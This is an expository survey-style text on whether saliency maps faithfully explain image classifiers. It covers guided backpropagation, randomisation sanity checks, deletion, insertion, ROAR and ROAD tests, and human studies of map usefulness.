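The first step is to average the filters that are on. Take a patch of two equally bright pixels, $(1,1)$, and four filters: $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(-2,0)$ and $(0,-2)$. The patch switches on the first two, and their average is $(1,1)$, which is the patch itself. Four filters are too few for this to work in general, since the patch $(3,1)$ switches on the same two filters and would also come back as $(1,1)$. A large number of random filters point in every direction. Those that are on lean to one side of the patch's direction as often as to the other, so their sideways parts cancel. Their parts along the patch's direction are all positive, because that is the condition for being on, so these parts add up. If filters that are off count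 as zero, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbb{1}[w\cdot y>0]\big]=\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

where $\lVert y\rVert$ is the patch's length as a vector. The result has the same pattern of light and dark as the patch, at a standard strength.

The second step weights each filter in the sum by $\max(v^c_{ij},0)$, the positive part of the signal from above, which also averages $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$. These weights are independent of the filters, so they scale the average without changing its direction. Keeping only the positive signals stops the terms from cancelling.

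The third step puts the patches back in their places. Away from the borders, every pixel lies in about the same number of patches. If the patches also have roughly equal lengths, the sum is the photograph multiplied by a constant, and scaling the map for display removes the constant:

$$M_c(x)\approx x$$

The class $c$ appears on the left side of the equation but not on the right, so the maps for "dog" and "soup bowl" are the same picture of the input. The assumption of equal lengths is only approximate, because real photographs have bright and dim patches. Dividing by $\lVert y\rVert$ strengthens the dim patches, which should even out the contrast but leave the scene recognisable.

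The number of filters needed depends on the size of the patches. For colour patches of 3 by 3 pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters are needed to keep the error in the average below 0.1. In their experiments, 256 random filters on patches of 7 by 7 pixels produced a recognisable tabby cat. A network in which every unit was connected to the whole photograph produced only noise, even with 4,096 units. When Nie and colleagues shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and used 70,000 such units, the result was still worse than with 64 filters on small patches. Image classifiers apply filters to small patches because this helps them classify, but it also makes the picture easy to recover.

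### Why the other two methods behave differently

In the same random network, the plain gradient gives noise. It keeps the negative signals, so the active filters are added with positive and negative signs equally often. If the two filters in the example have weights of 1 and −1, the sum is $(2,0)-(0,2)=(2,-2)$, which looks nothing like the patch. Over many filters the average is zero, leaving random speckle that differs from class to class. This map is ugly but faithful to the model, because the network's weights are random.

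DeconvNet also gives noise in this network, but for a different reason. It keeps only positive signals but passes them through all filters, whether they were on or off. In the example, all four filters enter the sum with positive weights, and on average they cancel.

With max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, DeconvNet starts to recover the photograph as guided backpropagation does. A filter that is off outputs zero, the lowest value a ReLU can give, so it rarely supplies the largest value. The positions that DeconvNet uses on its way back therefore nearly always belong to filters that were on, which restores the missing condition, $y>0$. The match is imperfect, because sometimes every filter in a window is off, and sometimes max-pooling drops a filter that is on because another has a larger value. Nie and colleagues suggest that these cases cause the odd texture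 in DeconvNet's pictures.

### From random networks to trained ones

Training changes the argument because the filters no longer point in every direction. In the first layer many of them detect edges, so a patch of plain wall may activate very few filters and fade from the map. Later convolutional layers remove more of the background. The map then shows only part of the photograph, which Nie and colleagues call partial image recovery.

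The class still has little influence. In a trained VGG-16, the signals from different units in the first fully connected layer produce nearly the same picture when they travel back to the pixels. The chosen class only sets the weights for mixing these pictures, and mixing near-copies with positive weights produces another near-copy. To measure the influence of the class, Nie and colleagues drew maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 photographs and computed the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for the other methods.

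They also changed a photograph of a panda by an amount too small to notice, so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. The guided backpropagation map still showed a clear panda, with no sign that the classifier's answer was "busby".

These maps do show which patches get through a trained model's convolutional layers. But when Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights into those layers and left the final layers random, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network. The final layers use what the network has detected to choose a class, and the map is supposed to explain that choice.

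### Scrambling the weights

A simple way to catch this failure is to damage the network and see whether the map changes. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights in the last layer of Google's Inception v3 with random numbers and drew the maps again. They then did the same to the next block of layers, and continued until no learned weights were left. They repeated the test on two smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The network soon loses its ability to classify, so a map that stays the same cannot explain how it classifies.

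In a longer study later that year, the team added a test in which they trained networks on pictures with randomly shuffled labels. A large enough network can memorise such labels, and theirs matched them on more than 95% of the training pictures while only guessing on new ones. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that maps for such a network should no longer highlight the parts of a picture that matter for its original label.

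The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. SmoothGrad's maps changed a great deal, but according to the textbook they ended as a noisy outline of the object rather than pure noise. Maps made by multiplying the gradient by the pixel values showed the outline of the bird in the test picture throughout.

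Guided backpropagation maps change when the network's early layers are scrambled, but they ignore the last layer, so the method still fails. Adebayo and colleagues originally reported no change however much of the network they scrambled. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the original study's code had kept the maps identical when the early layers were scrambled. The theory of Nie and colleagues predicts both the sensitivity to early layers and the insensitivity to the last one, because early layers determine which image patches reappear in the map, and an untrained network should reproduce nearly all of them.

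Sixt and colleagues also found the same failure in a larger group of methods. Many of these use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score as credit and has each unit divide its credit among its inputs. Some versions pass back only positive credit. Suppose that each unit gives two thirds of its credit to one input and one third to another:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&1/3\\1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^3\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.52\\0.48\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^3\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.48\\0.52\end{pmatrix}$$

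If one explanation starts from $(1,0)$ for "cat" and another from $(0,1)$ for "dog", the two are nearly the same after three layers. Sixt and colleagues proved that long products of matrices without negative entries generally behave this way, so the starting class eventually affects only the overall scale of the map. On VGG-16, one common version of LRP gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. Of the methods they tested that replace the gradient with a custom rule, only DeepLIFT avoided this problem. It lets positive and negative credit influence each other, and it failed too when they removed that interaction.

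They suggest three reasons why few researchers had noticed. When a map looks unreasonable, people can easily blame the network. Most standard test pictures show only one kind of object, so a map that ignores the class can still highlight the right object. For some uses, the failure may not matter much. In brain scans, for example, local details are enough to predict Alzheimer's disease, so a map that ignores the later layers can still mark the right evidence.

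### The edge detector

An edge detector marks places in an image where brightness changes sharply, using no classifier or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps and found that it closely resembled some of them. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", so a viewer who expects the classifier to use the bird's shape may take the outline as evidence that it does.

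A tiny network shows how an untrained classifier can produce a saliency map with edges. It slides one random 3-by-3-pixel filter over a picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel are on. In a patch of clear sky, all nine positions have the same input and are on or off together, so every pixel there gets the same value. At the edge of a roof, some positions are on and others are off, so the gradient changes and the roofline appears on the map even though the filter is random.

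Nie and colleagues also compared guided backpropagation with edge detection and found only a partial resemblance. On a trained VGG-16, the map looked much like an edge detector's output at first glance, but it left out some of the background that a plain edge detector would have kept.

### Integrated gradients: similar pictures, unrelated numbers

Integrated gradients gave the most disputed result. Its maps of handwritten digits still showed the digits clearly after the network was scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues compared the pixel rankings in maps from the original and scrambled networks, and for these digits the rank correlation stayed close to 1. In *A Note about*, a reply to the workshop version of the paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) showed that the correlation falls to 0 if the comparison keeps the plus and minus signs. Adebayo and colleagues also reported signed correlations in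 their longer study.

The maps showed only absolute values, so they hid any change of sign. Suppose three pixels in a stroke have credits of 3, −2 and 1, and after scrambling they have −3, 2 and −1. The ranking has reversed, but a map of the absolute values looks the same.

The rest of the similarity comes from the photograph, because multiplying by pixel values gives every black pixel a credit of zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST picture is black, so two maps of the same digit agree on most pixels. Sundararajan and Taly found that two unrelated lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are set to zero in the same places.

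When they left out the black pixels but still ignored the signs, the correlation dropped sharply after the first scrambling and levelled off at about 0.4. The brightness of the strokes could account for the remaining correlation. When they multiplied one digit by two different random lists of numbers, the resulting "maps" shared that brightness and had an average correlation of 0.424.

The numbers do depend on the learned weights, but a person looking at the usual display cannot see this. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledge that people look at the picture and not the numbers, and they recommend showing positive and negative credit separately. They also point out that stretching every map to the full range of brightness hides another clue, which is that the total credit shrinks towards zero as scrambling destroys the network's score for the original class.

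Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, removed the multiplication and repeated the test on Inception. From the third scrambled layer onwards, the maps looked random, and their structural similarity to the originals was about half that of the usual version. For a text classifier, both versions changed after scrambling. A network represents each word by many numbers that have no visible outline, and positive and negative credits largely cancel when the method adds them up for each word. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication. Without it, however, the method measures something different, and the credits no longer add up to the difference in score between the photograph and the baseline.

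### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of pictures alone could make a saliency method fail a sanity check. An MNIST picture contains one digit on a black background. A trained network should respond to the digit, but a random network will also respond mostly to the digit because the picture contains nothing else. So similar maps for the two networks don't necessarily mean that the method ignores the weights.

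They designed tasks in which a trained network and a random one should respond to different things:

- For half of the digits, they deleted half of the picture, and the network had to recognise which pictures were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network had to name the digit and another had to name the addition, and both reached 99% accuracy.
- They paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by the espresso. It was right about 77% of the time.

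On all three tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both gave visibly different maps for the trained and random networks. In the paired photographs, the trained network's maps marked only the espresso, while maps for a random network marked both halves. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation.

Their examples show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but not that it explains the chosen class. The third task trained the network to disregard baboons whatever class it predicted, and its convolutional layers could have learned to filter them out. If they did, then on Nie and colleagues' account guided backpropagation would leave the baboons out too. A harder test would be to compare one network's maps for two different classes on the same picture. Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues found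 that guided backpropagation falls short on this comparison.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the use of the tests for ranking methods. The usual score is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of the map $A$ before scrambling and the map $B$ after it. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

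where $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how far the two windows vary together, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each varies alone, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a $\sigma_{AB}$ of about zero, which makes the factor tiny. A method that drew fresh noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect result. The plain gradient is naturally noisy, so some of its good performance may come from the noise.

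Their other objection is that scrambling from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers cannot respond to it either, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark in both cases. Strong signals also tend to stay influential. If one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of contributing more after random weighting.

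Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes still resembled the originals. A faithful map should then change little too, and the test would penalise it for that.

A conflict between two kinds of evidence led them to these objections. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly when researchers scramble the network. But they clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients when researchers blur the parts of the photograph that a map ranks highest and measure the fall in the classifier's score. The two findings are compatible if most pictures show a single object. A method that recovers the busiest parts of the picture will often mark that object, and blurring it will lower the score, even if the method would have drawn the same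 map for any other class.

### Repairs, and what a pass is worth

These critics all accept the basic principle. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with a map that doesn't depend on it. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check for whether scrambling has any effect, but they advise against treating a larger change as a better result.

In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström and colleagues (2023) tried to repair the measurement by proposing two new versions. The first averages over several samples to reduce noise. The second replaces similarity scores with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random. They report that both are more reliable than the original, and a later paper, *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), presents the same two changes. The second version may score guided backpropagation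 too highly, because that method returns more detail from a random network than from a trained one.

The result of the scrambling test can depend on the score used to compare the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested the maps built into a classifier of medical images. After scrambling, their cosine similarity to the originals was 0.963, where 1 means the same pattern, so they seemed to fail. But the top tenths of the two sets of maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Smooth maps with no negative values can have a high cosine similarity even if their brightest areas are in different places. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the scrambling test but leaves out SSIM because of the problems Binder and colleagues described.

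The tests are still good at detecting methods that ignore the last layers. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a method called SplitLRP gave nearly the same pixel ranking after the last three layers of VGG-16 were scrambled, with a correlation of about 1.00. The tests can also show that a suspicious-looking map does depend on the model. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) resemble the output of an edge detector, but on 100 photographs the areas marked before and after scrambling had an average IoU of only 0.042. A viewer who dismissed these maps as edge drawings would probably have been wrong.

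A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights or on the training labels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting such methods, calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. One can easily invent a method that passes both tests but explains nothing. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and draw the resulting dots. It would pass because any change to the weights would change every dot.

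The comparison is also easy, because it tests whether a map can distinguish a working classifier from a ruined one. Someone choosing between the two toy classifiers has to distinguish two that both work. A method's map could change completely after scrambling and still mark the dog for the classifier that gets most of its score from the grass.

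## How is faithfulness measured without trusting the eye?

Randomisation tests change the network and check whether the map changes too. Researchers change the photograph instead when they want to choose between map A, which marks the dog, and map B, which marks the grass. They remove the parts that a map ranks highest and run the classifier again. If those parts mattered, the score should fall quickly.

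Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) popularised this approach in *RISE*. They considered the pointing game insufficient because it checks maps against hand-drawn boxes around the object, while a classifier may recognise cows by the grass. They wanted a test that depends only on the classifier's own output.

### Deletion

The deletion test blacks out the pixels that a map ranks highest, records the probability of the class, blacks out the next batch, and continues until the whole picture is black. If the recorded values are $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n$, the deletion score is the area under their curve:

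$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}$$

A lower score is better. The photograph of the dog on the lawn has three parts. Suppose map A ranks the dog first, then the grass, then the collar tag. Removing the parts in that order takes the classifier's score from 1 to 0.8, then 0.1, then 0. Map B ranks the grass first, then the dog, then the tag, which gives 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.

$$d_A=\frac{0.90+0.45+0.05}{3}\approx 0.467,\qquad d_B=\frac{0.65+0.20+0.05}{3}=0.30$$

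Map B does better on the test, as it should for a classifier that gets 0.7 of its score from grass. If the weights for dog and grass were swapped, the two results would swap too. The test can therefore distinguish the two classifiers, which a viewer could not do from the photograph, the score and the map alone.

Petsiuk and colleagues used the test to support their own method, RISE. It darkens random parts of a photograph thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. For the network ResNet-50, RISE had a mean deletion score of 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. The comparison favors RISE, because the method and the test both darken pixels.

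### What goes in the hole

To remove part of a photograph, a program has to fill the space with something else, such as black, grey, an average colour or a blur. In the calculation above, the filler contained no trace of grass. Suppose instead that the filler wipes out the dog and the tag but leaves a green smear in place of the lawn, and that the classifier treats the smear as 0.9 grass. Replacing the lawn then lowers the score by only 0.07.

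| Order of removal | Scores, empty filler | Deletion score | Scores, green filler | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A: dog, grass, tag | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0 | 0.467 | 1, 0.8, 0.73, 0.63 | 0.782 |
| Map B: grass, dog, tag | 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.30 | 1, 0.93, 0.73, 0.63 | 0.825 |

Map A now does better on the test, although the photograph, the classifier and both maps are unchanged. The green filler does not remove the grass, so the test cannot measure how much the grass matters.

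Fillers can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval patch of photograph on a plain background for a balloon. For deletion, they chose a constant colour instead of a blur, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings. These reasons are sensible, but anyone comparing two published deletion scores needs to check that both were computed with the same filler.

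### Insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues paired deletion with a second test, insertion, which starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. A larger area is better on this test. When the toy photograph is rebuilt from nothing, map A has an insertion score of 0.533 and map B has 0.70. Each is one minus the map's deletion score, as always happens when a classifier adds up separate contributions, both tests use the same filler, and the classifier's score runs from 1 for the full photograph to 0 for the completely filled one.

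The two tests can disagree when parts of the picture can substitute for each other. For example, a classifier might give a score of 0.8 if the dog's head, body or both are visible, and add 0.2 if grass is visible. Two maps could both rank the head first, but one ranks the body second and the other ranks the grass second.

| Ranking | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
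|---|---|---|
| Head, body, grass | 0.567 | 0.700 |
| Head, grass, body | 0.767 | 0.767 |

Deletion favours the map that ranks both the head and the body early, because the score stays high until both are gone, whereas insertion favours the map that ranks the grass straight after the head, because the body adds nothing once the head is visible. Neither result is a mistake, and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a related pattern on real photographs, where sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion.

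Deletion and insertion can rank methods in nearly opposite orders. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, ranked six methods on 5,000 small photographs. For a normally trained network, integrated gradients came first on deletion and last on insertion, while Grad-CAM did the reverse. The two rankings have a correlation of about −0.83. Some of this disagreement may come from the set-up, because they computed Grad-CAM at the network's first convolutional layer instead of the last and stopped after 45% of the pixels.

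They concluded that neither test was reliable and proposed a third, which adds a faint copy of the map to the photograph and measures how much accuracy falls. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. That outcome is close to guaranteed, because among small changes of equal size, a change along the gradient affects the score most, so the test favours maps that resemble the gradient.

### Remove and retrain

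Blacked-out photographs look unlike anything in a classifier's training data, so its score may fall because the picture is strange and not because the missing pixels mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the pictures was still there.

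Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore adds a training step:

1. Draw a map for every photograph in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each one with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time.

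The better the map, the more accuracy should fall when the pixels it ranks highest are removed. Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to three large collections of photographs. For three popular methods (the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation), removing the highest-ranked pixels lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. An edge detector did at least as well as these methods.

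SmoothGrad was no better than random either, and often did worse than the single maps it averages, although people tend to like its cleaner pictures. Two variants did far better than random. One squares the values before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, measures how much they vary across the noisy copies. Hooker and colleagues could not explain the size of the gain, but noticed that these variants removed whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

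### When the hole gives the answer away

Retraining creates a new problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed area. Suppose a map marks a dog perfectly. Removing the marked pixels leaves a dog-shaped grey hole, and a network trained on thousands of such pictures can learn that this shape means "dog". Accuracy then stays high, so the map appears to have missed the important pixels even though it marked them correctly.

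Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested this by training a network on the shapes alone, as black-and-white masks with no photograph. For one version of integrated gradients it reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained on the full photographs reached 85%. They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

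$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

Here $C$ is the class, $M$ is the mask and $x'$ is the photograph after filling. The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is how much the remaining pixels reveal about the class, which the test should measure. The second is how much the shape of the hole reveals about it. The last term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the network can locate the hole exactly, as it can with a flat grey filler.

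They make the hole hard to find by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four neighbours that share an edge with the pixel each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves for all of them together.

To check the result, Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, removing the most important pixels first in one ranking and the least important first in the other. With the flat filler, the two rankings were uncorrelated (−0.01). The new filler raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining almost unnecessary, since rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94. They therefore dropped the retraining and named the test ROAD (remove and debias). Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903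 for ROAR.

Agreement between two versions of a test is encouraging, but both could share a fault. ROAD hides the shape of a hole by filling it from neighbouring pixels. This may leave some of the evidence in place, since a small hole in a lawn is still green after it is filled. The same thing happens in the toy example.

### An advantage for blurry maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a fault that affects both ROAR and ROAD. They took finished maps and blurred them, without consulting the network or the photograph. By a theorem known as the data processing inequality, this cannot add information about the model:

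$$I(Z;\tilde{A}\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

$A$ is the original map, $\tilde{A}$ the blurred one, $X$ the photograph, and $Z$ the model and the map method. The blurred maps nevertheless scored better than the originals in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Smoothing the maps another way worked nearly as well. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's.

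The theorem is about information, which is not the same as faithfulness, so it proves less than it may seem to. A map that ranks every pixel in exactly the wrong order contains as much information as the correct map. Reversing the order would add no information but would make the map faithful. Blurring might also make a map more faithful by averaging away noise.

A simpler experiment by Song and colleagues avoids this objection. They removed half of the pixels from photographs of 200 bird species. A retrained network still reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. Neither pattern depended on the model or a saliency map, so the gap came entirely from the shape of the removed area. Scattered pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours, but a rectangle can cover the bird's whole head, which is harder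 to guess from the rest of the image.

This may explain part of Hooker and colleagues' results, because their successful variants removed compact areas while their random control removed scattered pixels. For a map with one large patch, a fairer control would remove a random patch of the same size.

### Planted cues

With all these tests, researchers have to infer what the classifier used. Planting a cue lets them know in advance. They might paste a small red square onto every training photograph of a dog and onto no others, then test the trained network on a photograph of an empty lawn with the square added. If the network classifies the lawn as a dog, it relies on the square, and a faithful map should mark it. This check is needed because a network may not learn to use the planted cue. The network may also use the animal itself, so a map that marks both the animal and the square is not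 necessarily wrong. A method that finds a compact square may still miss a cue spread over the whole picture, such as a sepia tint.

Hooker and colleagues used the same principle to check ROAR itself, with columns of numbers instead of photographs. Only 4 of the 16 features contained the signal, and all 16 shared a source of random noise. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that had no signal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would if the order were good. With retraining, accuracy held until those 12 were gone. They took this as proof that retraining is needed.

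The example can also support the opposite conclusion. Let $z$ be the signal and $\eta$ a much larger noise, and consider three features:

$$x_1=\tfrac{z}{10}+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta,\qquad x_3=\eta$$

A model can recover the signal perfectly by computing $x_1-\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_3=\tfrac{z}{10}$. Setting $x_2$ to zero brings back half of the noise, which swamps the signal, so this model relies on $x_2$. A retrained model would compute $x_1-x_3$ and recover the signal without $x_2$, so ROAR would count $x_2$ as unimportant. The 12 features in Hooker and colleagues' data can cancel noise in the same way, so the fast drop without retraining was at least partly a correct finding about the original model.

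ROAR is better at showing which pixels contain information that some network could use. Deletion comes closer to measuring which pixels this particular network used, but its scores are also affected by how strange the altered pictures look to the network.

### A test on breast scans

These choices matter in medical work too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared seven map methods on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. A transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information from them using learned weights called attention. The researchers ran the deletion test on 116 scans with four ways of removing a patch. Three replaced the patch with black, white, or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the patch out of the network's calculations, so it needs no filler.

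| Way of removing patches | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

The numbers are deletion scores, so lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout traces attention through the network's layers and weights it by the gradient for the class. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. Either Gradient Attention Rollout or Grad-CAM scores best, depending on the filler, but their margins of error overlap every time. Black filler disrupted the network so much that deleting patches in random order worked slightly better than following HiResCAM's map and almost as well as following any of the others.

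Other choices also changed the result. With attention masking, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, but Gradient Attention Rollout was ahead on deletion when only the first 30% of removals counted. The largest change came from whether the maps explained a single class or the whole decision. Some attention methods produce only one map for the whole decision. To compare Grad-CAM with them fairly, the researchers averaged its maps over the three classes and included negative as well as positive gradients. Its deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, the worst of any method except random order.

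The researchers recommend attention masking for transformers because it keeps the original brightness values and separates the methods more clearly. Clearer separation is useful, but it doesn't prove that the resulting ranking is right. The network also classified only 57% of the scans correctly, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate networks. The researchers also recommend comparing maps that explain a particular class separately from maps that don't, testing maps numerically before doctors interpret them, and not judging a map's quality by whether it looks clinically plausible.

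### The sharper map was less faithful

Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, compared Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps for their small network. It recognises the 38 hand signs of the Bangla alphabet, some of which differ only in the bend of one finger. Grad-CAM++ is a later version of Grad-CAM that weights each position in a feature map separately instead of averaging the gradient over the whole map. The Grad-CAM++ maps were concentrated on the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of the area around it.

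| | Random | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.211 | 0.110 | 0.081 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.605 | 0.774 | 0.888 |
| Average drop in confidence (lower is better) | – | 97.40% | 53.71% |

The results are averages over 200 test photographs. For the last row, Ahmed and Syfullah dimmed each photograph according to its map, so that only the marked area stayed bright, and measured how much confidence the network lost. With Grad-CAM++, the network lost nearly all its confidence. They concluded that the network combines evidence from the whole hand, and that the sharper maps leave out context it needs.

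The confidence figures are the weakest part of this argument, because a smaller bright area shows the network less of the photograph, however well chosen the area is. Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the pixels, and both favoured Grad-CAM. The deletion result is especially convincing, since *Making Sense of Dependence* found that this test tends to favour sharper maps. However, the random control used scattered pixels, and a hand-sized patch in a random place would have been a stricter control.

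Ahmed and Syfullah didn't ask anyone which maps looked better. But someone who knows that one finger can change a sign's meaning could easily prefer the map that highlights the fingers, and these measurements suggest that preference would be wrong.

### Equal accuracy, different maps

Even a perfect measure would not produce one correct map per photograph, because different models can use different parts of the same image. Re Depaolini and Hasson show how much such maps can differ. They trained six networks on human ratings of 1,367 AI-generated images, and two of them, Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, predicted the ratings almost equally well (correlations of 0.62 and 0.63).

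Each network was trained ten times from different random starting points. Grad-CAM maps from the same network were similar, with average correlations from 0.78 to 0.99. Agreement between networks was much weaker. Maps drawn by masking small squares of the image had average correlations near zero between networks, except for a moderate 0.35 between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which are closely related.

Some of the consistency within each network comes from retraining only a small final part and keeping the rest fixed. The maps could also be faithful despite agreeing only weakly between networks. The two VGG networks predicted authenticity almost entirely through image quality, while the other four also picked up something specific to authenticity, so their maps ought to differ. Re Depaolini and Hasson did not run faithfulness tests that could separate real differences between the networks from errors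 in the maps.

Having seen a good map from one accurate model is not enough to tell whether a map is right for another model.

### What disagreement means for human judgement

Even when the measures conflict, they have two advantages over judging maps by eye. They run the classifier, and researchers can look for faults in them by changing the filler or adding a better control.

The conflict between fillers weakens claims that people have chosen badly. If most viewers prefer map A to map B, a researcher who fills the holes with black would report that they picked the less faithful map, while one who fills them with green would report that they picked the more faithful one. To show that participants chose wrongly, a study therefore needs a result that holds for several fillers, or a planted cue that establishes what the classifier used.

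Agreement between people and a measure should be interpreted with the same care. Blurring a map removes specks, which probably makes it easier to read, and also improves its results on ROAR and ROAD. If viewers prefer the smoother of two maps and it also does better on one of these tests, the test result adds little independent support for their choice.

People can often avoid the problem by checking one claim at a time. To find out whether the lawn matters, they can replace it with sand, then snow, then carpet, without ranking every pixel or computing an area under a curve. If the score for "dog" falls from 1.0 to 0.3 each time, the drop is very unlikely to come from a quirk of one filler, and map A doesn't show the main reason for the answer.

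## Can people tell a faithful map from a faulty one?

In most studies of saliency maps, participants cannot edit the photograph and rerun the classifier, so they would be unable to tell the two toy classifiers apart. But some faults are much more obvious than highlighting the dog when the classifier relied on the grass. If a model estimates a person's age and the map highlights the wall behind them, a viewer has good reason to suspect the map or the model. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested whether people respond to faults this obvious.

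### Guessing ages with good and bad maps

They recruited 1,058 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who guessed ages from photographs of faces. One randomly chosen group guessed alone. Another also saw the prediction of a neural network that was roughly as good at the task as people are, beating earlier human guesses on 46.9% of photographs. Three more groups saw the prediction with a saliency map:

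- Genuine maps came from the network that made the prediction. Chu and colleagues drew them with integrated gradients, and they mostly marked the areas around the eyes and lines on the face.
- Spurious maps came from a second network. Its training photographs had backgrounds that the researchers had brightened or darkened according to the person's age, so it learned to use the background. Its maps often marked both the face and the background.
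- Random maps had no connection with any network or with the photograph. A program scattered soft blobs around a point near the edge of the picture.

All the predictions came from the same good network, so only the maps differed. A spurious map could be faithful to the second network, but it misrepresented how the good network made the prediction shown beside it.

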